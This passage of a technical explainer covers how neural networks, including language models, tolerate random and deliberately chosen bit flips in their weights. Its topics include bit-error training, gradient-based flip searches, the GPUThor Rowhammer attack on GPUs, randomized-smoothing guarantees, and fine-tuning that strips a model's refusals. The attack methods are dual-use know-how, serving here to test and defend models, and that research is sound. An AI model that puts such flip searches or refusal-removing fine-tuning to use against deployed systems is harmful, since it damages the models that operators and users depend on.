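Stutz and colleagues checked this explanation by training a clipped network to aim for 90% confidence instead of 100%. Its error at a bit error rate of 1% rose from 13.1% to 29.4%, almost as high as without clipping. When the clipping limit was too tight, at c = 0.025, the network could no longer become confident and got 7.1% of images wrong even without bit errors.

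### Training with random bit errors

Random bit-error training exposes the network to faults while it learns. Each training step works as follows:

1. Clip the weights and convert them to integers.
2. Compute the gradient with the intact integers.
3. Flip each bit with probability p, using a fresh draw, and compute a second gradient with the damaged integers.
4. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the original floating-point weights.

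Bit flips from the start of training can stop the network from learning, so Stutz and colleagues introduced them only after the loss had fallen below a set level. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that 8-bit networks misclassified, averaged over 50 draws of bit errors.

| Defence | No bit errors | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 4.3 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 68.7 |
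| With one clipping limit for all layers | 4.8 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| With a separate limit for each layer | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| With separate limits and 1% random bit errors in training | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

Clipping accounts for most of the improvement. At a bit error rate of 1%, the standard deviation between draws also fell, from 6 percentage points with robust quantization alone to 0.2 with all three measures.

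The fresh draws in step 3 are essential. When the team trained a network on one fixed pattern of bit errors at a rate of 2.5%, it misclassified 7.9% of images with that pattern in place, but 14.1% when they removed some of the errors to bring the rate down to 1%. The network had apparently come to depend on the faults. A network trained on fresh draws misclassified 7.3% of images on the real chip whose errors cluster in columns, at a bit error rate of about 1.1%.

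But training with errors protected the network only against errors in the same kind of data. A network trained with 1% errors in its weights still got 22.4% of images wrong when 0.5% of the bits in the images flipped, and 19.8% when the flips were in its activations instead.

### The same networks under chosen flips

To choose harmful flips, Stutz and colleagues adapted projected gradient ascent to integers. At each step, their search moves the weights uphill on the loss, converts them to integers and keeps only the largest changes, up to the permitted number of flips and with no more than one flip per weight. Adversarial bit-error training uses a short version of this search in place of the random flips. Training then minimizes

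average over examples of [ max L(damaged weights), over all sets of at most ε flips ]

The next table shows the percentage of images misclassified after the worst of 80 searches. The last three networks all had robust quantization and a clipping limit of 0.05.

| Defence | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
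| Clipping | 20.5 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| Clipping and 2% random bit errors in training | 14.7 | 33.9 | 54.2 | 80.4 |
| Clipping and up to 160 chosen flips in training | 15.2 | 26.2 | 55.1 | 77.4 |

With up to 320 chosen flips, the full set of defences lowered the error from above 90%, which is no better than guessing, to 26.22%. Most of that reduction came from clipping and from training with flips, whether chosen or random. The test with up to 320 flips was the only one in which training with chosen flips was clearly better than training with random ones.

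The clipped network did far better in the random test than in the adversarial one. It got 7.2% of images wrong at a bit error rate of 1%, which flips about 440,000 of its bits, and 60.8% wrong with 320 chosen flips.

The team was surprised that random-error training succeeded, because training on randomly altered images usually gives little protection against adversarial examples. They attribute its success to the number of flips. A rate of 2% flips about 880,000 bits in every training step, including about 110,000 top bits, whereas the attacks flipped at most 640. The linear estimate used earlier for ResNet-18 supports this explanation. If the gradient entries follow a bell curve, 320 chosen flips raise the loss about 180 times as much as 320 random ones, but only three or four times as much as 880,000 random ones. Training at a realistic error rate for ordinary memory would probably not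 have this effect, because one error per million bits would flip only about 44 bits per step.

Random-error training also worked less well on other tasks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with 20% random errors got 10.1% of images wrong after 80 chosen flips and 69.9% wrong after 160. Training with chosen flips reduced the error rate after 160 flips to 28.3%. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, random-error training was no better than clipping alone after 80 flips, and every network got more than 96% of images wrong after 240 flips.

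These results also show that a weak search can make a network look safe. When the search maximized the loss, 320 flips produced an error of only 8.5% in the network without clipping and 24.0% in the clipped one, which would have suggested that clipping was harmful. When the search tried to push every image into a single class, the errors became 91.2% and 35.2%. Restricting the search to the clipped network's first layer then raised its error to 60.8%. The search over all the weights could have picked the same flips but missed them, so the true worst case for the best-defended network may also be higher than 26.2%.

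Progressive bit search led to an even greater underestimate of the danger. It needed an average of 2,253 bit flips to raise the error of the network trained with random errors above 90%, while the team's own search raised it to 80% with 640 flips.

### Spreading a sensitive channel

Retraining a large language model with bit errors is expensive. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen propose a defence that needs no training and addresses the weakness they had traced in OPT-125M, an unusually active input channel that multiplies errors in its weights. They use an orthogonal matrix Q, which gives the identity matrix when multiplied by its own transpose (QQᵀ = I). If X stands for a layer's inputs and W for its weights, then

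XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The memory holds QᵀW instead of W, and the program multiplies the inputs by Q as the model runs. In exact arithmetic, the layer's output doesn't change.

The method builds Q from a small operation that mixes two channels:

(a, b) → ( (a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2 )

If a is 6 and b is 0, both channels end up with 4.24. Each further round of mixing doubles the number of channels that share the original value and divides the size in each channel by √2. After k rounds, a value x is spread over 2ᵏ channels, with a size of |x|/2^(k/2) in each. Ordinary channels go through fewer rounds than sensitive ones, which saves computation.

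In OPT-125M, nine rounds spread the critical channel's input of 6 over 512 channels, leaving about 0.27 in each. A flip that changes one stored weight by 0.1 then changes the output by about 0.03 instead of 0.6. This calculation covers only one channel's contribution at a time, and Liu and Chen point out that contributions from several channels can still add up in the same place.

None of the four rotated models failed in 1,000 random draws each, and even their worst results were mild. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity never rose above 8.4, whereas it had reached 32,500 without the defence. The four models didn't include OPT-125M, which had failed most often without the defence.

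Liu and Chen then ran progressive bit search on eight models, repeating the search for each defence so that it could adapt to the rotated weights. Without protection, every model's perplexity passed 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, perplexity passed 100 at the 79th flip for OPT-125M and at the 99th for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and it stayed below 100 for all 100 flips on the other six. A general-purpose rotation designed for compressing models did equally well on the five largest models but worse on the three smallest.

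Here, the protection against random faults carried over to chosen ones, at least against this search. But progressive bit search has missed much smaller sets of destructive flips in other language models, so its flip counts are weak evidence of safety. The amount of mixing also matters. With the setting Liu and Chen used for large models, the perplexity of SmolLM2-360M passed 1,300 after 50 flips. They compared settings using the same attack, so a different attack would be a fairer test of their choice.

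Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows the rotation and wants to reproduce a known single-bit failure. On three models, copying its effect took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips. These counts apply to imitating one particular fault, and they acknowledge that another attack may need fewer flips.

These tests again left out the word embeddings, normalization parameters and quantization steps. Random bit flips in such high-precision values have lowered other language models' accuracy to chance. The rotation can't simply be extended to the normalization parameters, because scaling each channel separately and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then scaling.

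The rotation also adds its own data, which the tests assumed to be free of errors. Each layer needs six bytes per input channel to record the order of the channels, the depth of mixing and a sign. A layer with 4,096 inputs therefore needs 196,608 bits, about 59 of which would flip at the bit error rate used in the random test. A wrong entry in the channel order would send an input to the wrong weights, so the tester should either flip these bits too or keep them in protected memory.

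### Defences that pass only one test

Liu and Chen ran the same tests on two older defences. FaR rewires a model's most vulnerable connections so that other connections share their work. Like the rotation, it had no failures in 1,000 random draws on any of the four models. But under progressive bit search, all eight models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 46 flips. The random test did not reveal this difference between the two defences.

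RADAR had the opposite problem. It computes a short signature for each group of 512 weights, compares it with a stored copy and suppresses any group that doesn't match. This delayed the damage from chosen flips on several models, though all eight models tested still passed the threshold within 100 flips. Under random flips, models with RADAR failed in all 1,000 draws, while the unprotected models failed in at most 3.4%.

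A group of 512 8-bit weights contains 4,096 bits, so at a bit error rate of 0.0003 it has 1.2 flips on average, and about 71% of groups have at least one. RADAR therefore suppressed a large share of the model, even though most of those flips would have been harmless, and this caused the collapse. Liu and Chen note that the result reflects the high error rate, not RADAR's general ability to detect faults. At one flip per million bits, only about 0.4% of groups would contain an error.

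Another proposed defence is to store each weight as a single bit for its sign, so that no flip can produce an unusually large weight. But *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that three chosen sign flips reduced the accuracy of a binary ResNet-18 by 61%, and five reduced it by 90%. The number of flips a binary network withstands has also depended on the search used to choose them. Stutz and colleagues cite a binary network that withstood 541 flips when its designers tested it, but only 35 when another team used a search that aimed for a particular wrong answer.

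### Networks trained to resist altered images

Adversarial training usually means training a network on images that an attacker has altered slightly. Two studies found that this makes the weights less tolerant of faults.

Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Scaling Factors*, ran about ten million bit-flip experiments on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They added a circuit to a working AI accelerator that flipped bits in the weights or activations just before multiplication, and counted a failure whenever the network's prediction changed. Adversarial training raised the average failure rate across a wide range of mostly severe fault patterns from 29% to 47% for ResNet-20 and from 22% to 43% for ResNet-56. With flips in the weights alone, the rate rose from 19% to 30% for ResNet-20 and from 17% to 30% for ResNet-56.

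The team blames larger quantization steps. Adversarial training stretched the range of values inside the network, so some layers needed steps up to seven times as large, and each flip caused a larger error. To counter this, they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The steps in the convolutional layers returned to about their usual size, and the overall failure rates fell to 40% and 36%.

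That closed little more than a third of the gap, and failures caused by flips in weights didn't fall at all, so larger steps can be only part of the explanation. As the earlier rescaling examples showed, a larger step does no harm if the weights have grown by the same factor. Fasfous and colleagues suspect the normalization parameters, which weight decay doesn't directly affect. The definition of failure may also contribute. The adversarially trained networks classified only about 82% of images correctly, compared with 92–93% for the ordinary ones. Many of their predictions may therefore have been less certain, and a smaller error could have changed them.

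The newer evidence is much weaker. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (August 2026), Dangarikar and Merkel tested a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST. They set randomly chosen weights to zero, 10% at a time, to imitate dead cells. The adversarially trained version began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the gap was clear once more than 20% of the weights were zero.

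Dangarikar and Merkel trained only five networks for each setting, and the results varied widely. With 40% of the weights at zero, the adversarially trained networks averaged 70.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 31.1 percentage points, so the standard error of the average is about 14 points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this spread probably means that one or two of the five networks lost most of their accuracy while the rest still worked well. Dangarikar and Merkel describe their results as showing a direction rather than a precise effect.

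Together, the studies give a good reason to repeat the fault tests after adversarial training, but they don't show how large the loss will be on another network. Both used random faults, so they also don't show whether adversarial training makes a network easier or harder to damage with deliberately chosen bit flips.

### Error-correcting memory

Error correction repairs the stored bits before the network uses them, so it doesn't depend on how sensitive the network is. The usual code can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. If three or more are wrong, it can change a correct bit instead, which leaves a silent error.

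If flips are independent, the probability that a 64-bit word contains at least two is

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ − 64p(1 − p)⁶³ ≈ 2,016 p² for small p

where 2,016 is the number of pairs among 64 bits. Because the probability depends on the square of p, it falls very quickly at low error rates. The table applies it to the 52 billion weight bits of the 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B, which fill about 816 million words.

| Bit error rate | Chance of two or more flips in a word | Words with two or more | Words with three or more |
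|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.5% | 110 million | 22 million |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 16,000 | 34 |
| one in a million | 2 in a billion | 1.6 | 0.00003 |

At one error per million bits, error correction reduces about 52,000 flips to one or two damaged words, and it would almost certainly detect those. At a 1% error rate, it is almost useless, which is why designers of low-voltage chips look for other defences. The error rate is the probability that a bit flips before the memory next corrects it, so frequent checks help by leaving less time for a second flip. Flips that cluster within words make uncorrectable errors more common than the table suggests.

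An attacker can raise the error rate. *GPUThor*, published by a University of Toronto team in August 2026, reports a Rowhammer attack on four NVIDIA workstation GPU models that caused up to about 500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the strongest earlier GPU attack. With error correction off, the team counted errors within 16-byte blocks, the size that the GPUs' error correction is thought to protect. They found 387 double-bit errors, which error correction could have detected but not repaired, and two triple-bit errors, which it would have missed.

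The number of double-bit errors is close to what chance would produce at such a high flip rate. On the most vulnerable card, the RTX A5000, about one bit in 23,000 flipped. Independent flips at that rate would cause about 260 double-bit errors in the memory tested, and the team found 306. The attack could therefore cause double-bit errors without aiming two flips at the same block. The independence formula still worked reasonably well, but ordinary faults would not produce that error rate.

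With error correction on, the attack caused an average of one uncorrectable error per hour on an RTX A6000, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. For a company running a model, most of these errors would interrupt service rather than produce a wrong answer. But the team also observed triple-bit errors that the error-correcting code miscorrected without raising an alarm, and used uncorrectable errors to take control of the host computer.

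The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA still advises customers to turn on error correction, isolate memory, monitor error counts and restrict untrusted programs. NVIDIA reports that the same attack patterns caused no flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory. If untrusted programs can run on an affected card, an evaluator should still test chosen flips, even with error correction on. If they can't, the figures for independent flips remain a reasonable starting point.

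## Judging a robustness claim that rests on noise

Random noise almost never produces the worst weight change of a given size, but a noise test can still put a strict limit on that change's effect. The limit comes from a theorem about randomized smoothing, a method first developed for noise on images. Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to weights in their study of basins in language models. The limit covers only tiny changes and applies to a slightly different model from the one most people run.

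### What noise can prove

Take any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A smoothed model is the average behaviour of a network over random draws of noise on its weights. Let q be its score under Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. If someone then changes the weights by any amount of L2 length r, the smoothed model still scores at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) − r/s )

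Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The noisy copies of the network form a cloud around the original weights, and the change shifts the whole cloud by a distance r. If r is much smaller than s, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so a network that does well across the first can't do badly across the second. The formula assumes the least favourable arrangement of failures, with all of them beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. That boundary starts Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations from the centre, and the change brings it r/s standard deviations closer. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula because only distance along the change matters.

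In the published example, Qwen2.5-7B refuses at least 90% of the harmful requests in AdvBench under noise of 0.003 on every weight. With s = 0.003 and q = 0.9, the guarantee is as follows.

| Length of the change (r) | Guaranteed score of the smoothed model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.0038 | 0.51 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The score stays above 0.5 for changes of length up to 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. The noise has a length of about 250 to 260, depending on whether one counts 7 or 7.6 billion weights. A noise test therefore guarantees this only for changes at least about 65,000 times shorter than the noise.

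A higher score raises the limit only slowly. If the smoothed model refused 99.9% of requests, the limit would rise to 0.0093. Doubling the noise doubles the limit only if the score stays the same. Chen and colleagues also list a guaranteed length of about 0.01, which at s = 0.003 would require a smoothed score of 99.96%.

The paper gives the noise level in this example as 0.003 in the main text but as both 0.01 and 0.03 in the appendix. Even the largest of these would give a limit of only 0.038, about half as far as one fine-tuning run on AdvBench moved the weights. The training that turned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B into the chat version moved its weights by 26. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

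### Why the deployed model is not covered

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing replaces a deterministic classifier with a noise-averaged one. A company that runs the original weights without noise is running a different model from the smoothed one. If a small change moves those weights into a narrow region where every answer is wrong, the deployed model fails completely. The smoothed score barely falls, because most of the noisy copies land outside that region and still work.

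To benefit from the guarantee, the company would have to run the noisy model and average its scores over many draws of the noise for each request. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) lists the time this takes as the method's main weakness. Chen and colleagues suggest using a single draw, which in their experience gives similar results. But with an average score of 0.9, up to a fifth of the draws can score below 0.5. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker chooses the change without seeing the noise, so it doesn't cover someone who can read the noisy weights and tailor the change to them.

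A single bit flip can exceed the limit too. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.1, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by about 0.1, which is 26 times the limit of 0.0038. In that layer, the guarantee would cover a single flip only if it was in one of the three lowest bits.

Even storing the model in 8-bit form exceeds the limit. If every layer uses the same rounding step, rounding moves a typical weight by only about 0.0002, but the combined change across 7 billion weights has a length of 19, or about 5,000 times the limit. The theorem guarantees nothing beyond the limit, but the model won't necessarily fail there, since rounding usually does little harm.

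### What "over 90% of directions" means

Chen and colleagues' other statistical claim is that, with 99% confidence, over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score intact at a noise level of 0.01. The 90% is a share of all random directions. The 99% confidence means that if the true share were 90% or less, a result this good would occur at most 1% of the time.

Only 44 independent draws without a failure are needed to show with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are safe. If exactly 90% were safe, the chance of 44 safe draws in a row would be 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.0097, which is just under 1%. Chen and colleagues used a two-sided interval, which splits the 1% between the upper and lower limits and would need 51 draws without a failure.

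The reported sample size is 100,000 draws. If none had failed, the claim could have covered over 99.99% of directions. If the lower limit was close to 90%, about 9,750 draws must have failed. The same sentence could therefore describe 44 draws with no failures or 100,000 draws with thousands of failures, so a reader needs both the number of draws and the number of failures.

A small test can also reject a good model. If 99% of directions are safe, 44 draws will all be safe only 64% of the time. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* describes this as a trade-off between the number of samples, the risk of wrongly claiming robustness and the risk of wrongly denying it.

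However many random draws a tester makes, the claim gives no information about the directions it doesn't cover. Changing the weights along those directions could remove one of the model's refusals or all of them. The worst direction is so rare that it hardly affects the percentage of safe directions. A tester could raise that percentage from 90% to 99.9999% without learning anything about a change that an attacker can compute from the gradient.

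### Bounding the worst case directly

Other methods put a limit on the deployed network itself. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, start from the margin, the lead of the correct class's score over the runner-up's. If K is the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move, a change of length r can alter the prediction only if

margin ≤ √2 × K × r

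The √2 is there because a change can lower one score while raising the other. For one image run through a ResNet-18, the margin was 2.55 and K was about 564, so no change shorter than 0.0032 should alter the answer.

Evans and Tanner had trained this network to misclassify certain images after pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero. Pruning 16% of the weights moved them by a total of 0.073 and did not change the prediction, while pruning 17% moved them by 0.091 and did. The limit held, but the change that altered the prediction was more than 20 times as large. Either the limit is too cautious or a much smaller harmful change exists in another direction.

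The 0.0032 figure is also an estimate, because Evans and Tanner measured K at the current weights, while a strict proof needs the steepest rate anywhere within the allowed distance. They also derive an exact formula for the smallest harmful change to a single layer. In a five-layer test network, the formula gave a minimum of 0.104 for the fourth layer, and a search found a harmful change of size 0.110. The formula requires later layers to be reversible, at least locally. For Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, they used a linear approximation and describe the result as a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

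When every weight may move by up to ε, a limit on L-infinity size is more useful. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derive one by following the largest possible error through the layers. For changes to the last layer alone, the margin can shrink by at most

2ε × (sum of the layer's inputs)

If the inputs add up to 20 and the margin is 2, the prediction is safe for any ε below 0.05. An error in an earlier layer can grow in every layer after it. If the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 5, each later layer can multiply the error by 5, so ten layers can multiply it by almost 10 million. Real errors partly cancel, so the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

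Tsai and colleagues tested their theory on a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits with about 111,000 weights. Adding their bound and a penalty on large weights to the training objective roughly doubled a summary measure of accuracy under a gradient-based search. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes software that automatically derives related bounds, including bounds for changes to the weights, for many kinds of network.

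Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, check bit flips directly. Their tool first allows one stored parameter to take every value that the permitted flips could produce, and calculates a range that must contain the network's outputs. If the correct answer scores highest throughout that range, the parameter is safe. If not, the tool turns the question into an optimization problem with whole-number variables, and a solver either proves safety or finds a harmful flip. This second step works only for networks with simple piecewise-linear activations.

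The largest network in which they checked every parameter had 129,900 of them. They ran 360 tests on it, varying the image, the number format and the number of flipped bits. The tool proved the network safe in 296 tests, found a harmful flip in 10 and reached the one-hour limit in 54. For larger networks, of up to 6.06 million parameters, they checked only a sample of the parameters.

They also tested networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. In each of the six groups of tests, the first step proved at least 98% of the parameters safe on average. Yet the tool found a harmful flip in 133 of 165 tests, proved 14 safe and ran out of time in 18. A high percentage of safe parameters is therefore a poor summary when an attacker needs only one unsafe parameter.

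The proofs assume that the attacker alters one parameter at a time, flipping up to four of its bits. Covering two altered parameters in the network with 129,900 parameters would mean checking about 8.4 billion pairs. Each proof also covers only the inputs the tester specifies.

| Method | Change it covers | Largest network reported | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Chen and colleagues) | any change up to an L2 length | 7 billion weights | average score of the smoothed model |
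| Margin bound (Evans and Tanner) | any change up to an L2 length | Phi-2, by estimate only | one input |
| Error propagation (Tsai and colleagues) | a limit on each weight | about 111,000 weights in the main test | one input |
| Verification (Zhang and colleagues) | up to four flips in one parameter | 129,900 parameters, all checked | specified inputs |

No method covered here can prove that a deployed language model with billions of weights will survive a deliberately chosen bit flip. Evaluators of large models have to rely on searches, which can find harmful changes but can't rule them out.

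### A classifier on a satellite

The following claims are invented, but each rests on a test that this field commonly uses. The first comes from the maker of a satellite that sorts photographs with an 8-bit ResNet-18:

> "Our classifier is radiation-hardened. Gaussian noise equal to 2% of the largest weight in each layer did not reduce its accuracy."

Cosmic rays strike at random, so a random test is appropriate, but Gaussian noise is the wrong fault model. Noise of 2% matches the average error from about 28,000 simultaneous bit flips, far more than radiation would normally cause in a day. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't measure the chance that one particle strike ruins the classifier.

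A better test would simulate one strike per trial. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, pick a random position in memory and flip a run of neighbouring bits. In their model, 33% of strikes flip more than one bit, and the average is 2.65. They note that the commercial hardware in small satellites typically has no error correction. Even with error correction, the weights could go only 62% longer between reloads before errors grew by 5% (the median over six tasks), because ordinary error correction can't repair the larger bursts.

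The buyer wants to know how many failures to expect:

failures per year = fault rate × bits × 365 × failure probability per fault × number of satellites

The first part of this formula follows *Neuromorphic Satellite Intelligence* (2026), which multiplies the fault rate by the number of bits and the time. Suppose the maker simulates 3,000 strikes and none lowers accuracy by more than five percentage points. By the rule of three, we can then be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of strikes would lower it by more than that. The table uses this bound for the network's 93.5 million bits and a fleet of 81 satellites, the size of a cluster that Google researchers have proposed for computing in orbit. It counts each upset as one strike.

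| Orbit and source | Upsets per bit per day | Upsets per satellite per year | Fleet failures per year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, *Safe-NEureka* | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 17 | 1.4 |
| Geostationary orbit, quiet sun, *Safe-NEureka* | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | 159 | 13 |
| Low Earth orbit at 600 km, *Neuromorphic Satellite Intelligence* | 10⁻⁸ | 341 | 28 |

The two estimates of the fault rate in low Earth orbit differ by a factor of 20, so the rate is as important as the network test. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) reports that radiation flips bits in commercial memory at least hundreds of times a day. In 8 gigabytes, the higher rate would cause about 640 flips a day and the lower one about 32, so a cautious buyer would use the higher rate.

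The size of the fleet matters just as much. At the lower rate, a single satellite should fail less than once in 50 years, but the fleet could have a failure most years. Reloading the weights every day would keep each failure short and stop bit flips from accumulating.

A worst-case result would mislead this buyer. The earlier gradient search ruined ResNet-18 with 13 carefully chosen flips, a set that random upsets are extremely unlikely to reproduce. At 17 upsets a year, a satellite has about 13 in nine months, but reaching that count is no reason to expect the classifier to fail within its first year.

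The calculation no longer holds in a severe solar storm. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) cites rates of up to 10⁻² upsets per bit per day in geostationary orbit during extreme events, or about 935,000 a day in this network. The test also leaves out errors in the computation itself. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues exposed one of Google's AI chips to a proton beam and saw about one silent corruption per 17 rad of radiation. At an estimated 150 rad a year in orbit, that is about nine per chip per year, or about 700 a year across 81 satellites with one chip each. The chip's logic and on-chip memory were the most sensitive parts.

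*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that designers must limit the probability that corrupted data of any kind reaches a mission's outputs. A test of stored weights covers only part of that. The maker could truthfully write:

> "We simulated 3,000 particle strikes on the stored weights, and none reduced accuracy by more than five percentage points. With 95% confidence, at most one strike in 1,000 does more damage. At published upset rates for low Earth orbit, a fleet of 81 satellites that reload their weights daily should have at most 1.4 to 28 such failures a year. These figures exclude severe solar storms and errors during computation."

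### A cloud model that shares memory with strangers

The second claim comes from a company that rents out an 8-bit language model on servers where other customers run their own programs:

> "Our model withstands Rowhammer attacks. In 1,000 trials at one flipped bit per million, its benchmark scores did not change."

The trials are useful evidence about accidental faults, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate at that bit error rate is below 0.3%. But an attacker doesn't draw bit flips from the same distribution, so multiplying this failure rate by a hardware fault rate doesn't give a useful estimate of the risk from an attack. All copies of a model share the same critical bits, so an attacker with a downloaded copy can search for them once and use the result against many servers.

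Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing defence can definitively remove every risk from bit-flip attacks. Their verification method can't determine whether this company's model is vulnerable to them, because the model is thousands of times larger than the biggest network they checked in full.

The company therefore needs to use more than one method to search for chosen flips, and the search should cover the high-precision quantization steps and normalization parameters as well as the 8-bit weights. It should separately test random bit flips in the high-precision values. The company should also check whether another customer's program can reach the same physical memory. If it can't, the random trials become the more relevant test again.

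Searches on similar models have often found a single destructive flip. If this one does too, the company could say:

> "Random flips at a rate of one per million bits caused no failures in 1,000 trials. A search found a single bit whose flip makes the model unusable, and there may be others. We therefore rely on error correction and on keeping other customers' programs off the same memory. The model itself offers no protection if those measures fail."

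The revised claim sounds much weaker, but it directs a security reviewer to the measures on which the model's safety depends.

### Refusals that survive noise

The third claim comes from a developer that publishes a language model's weights:

> "The model's safety training is robust. Its refusals survived Gaussian noise many times larger than the changes made by fine-tuning."

Both sentences could be based on correct measurements. In Chen and colleagues' data, noise of 0.003 on every weight moves the weights about 3,500 times as far as a fine-tuning run on AdvBench does. But fine-tuning follows a gradient, and moving the model in that direction quickly destroyed its refusals. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

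Even requests that are not openly harmful can yield a harmful direction. Chen and colleagues computed one gradient from programming examples with hidden security flaws and another from safe solutions to the same tasks. Moving Qwen2.5-7B's weights along the first gradient eliminated its refusals much sooner than moving them along the second. Its general-knowledge score was about equally stable in both cases, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the difference.

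A perfect refusal score under noise can also be misleading, because a model that produces nonsense doesn't give harmful help, and a judge may count that as safe. The refusals Chen and colleagues print at a noise level of 0.01 are fluent, but in their other measurements the same model could no longer solve any programming problems at 0.006. A tester should therefore report how useful the noisy model remains alongside how often it refuses.

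The test also doesn't support a claim about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Chen and colleagues show how to treat swapping one token for another as a small change to the first layer's weights, but they call this analysis heuristic. It works for tokens with almost identical internal representations, such as a word with and without a leading space, but they say it doesn't extend to attacks that substantially change how the text splits into tokens.

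To find out whether someone can remove the refusals, the developer has to try. That means fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, on harmless ones and on flawed code, with several learning rates, and measuring refusals after each run. Noise remains the right test for a narrower question, such as whether the refusals will survive on an analog chip with similar errors. Without the fine-tuning tests, the developer could say:

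> "Under Gaussian noise of 0.003 on every weight, the model refused at least 90% of AdvBench requests on average. This suggests small, random errors in the weights will rarely remove its refusals. We did not test deliberate fine-tuning, which has removed other models' refusals with as few as ten examples."

### What a report should state

A claim can be narrow and still be useful. Dangarikar and Merkel, for example, write that their study concerns random hardware faults and set it apart from attacks that choose which bits to flip. A reader can judge a robustness claim if the report gives the following information:

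- The cause of the faults, and whether anyone can choose where they occur. If the report covers attackers, it should describe what they can read and change.
- The fault model, and the measurements that connect it to the hardware.
- The number format, the tensors that the test changed, and the ones it assumed to be intact, including biases, normalization parameters and quantization steps.
- The size of the change as an L2 length, as a largest single change and, for stored bits, as a number of flips. The noise level also needs a comparison with the weights in each layer.
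- The number of independent draws, the number of failures and the confidence limit. The report should say whether each draw stayed in place for the whole test set.
- The definition of failure, which the tester should fix before the first trial, with the fault-free score, the median and the worst score.
- The methods, objective and computing time of any search for harmful changes, and the smallest harmful change it found. If nobody ran a search, the report should say so.
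- For a mathematical guarantee, the largest change it covers, the inputs it applies to, and whether it concerns the deployed network or a smoothed one.
- For accidental faults, the fault rate and its source, the time between reloads, the number of devices and the expected number of failures per year.
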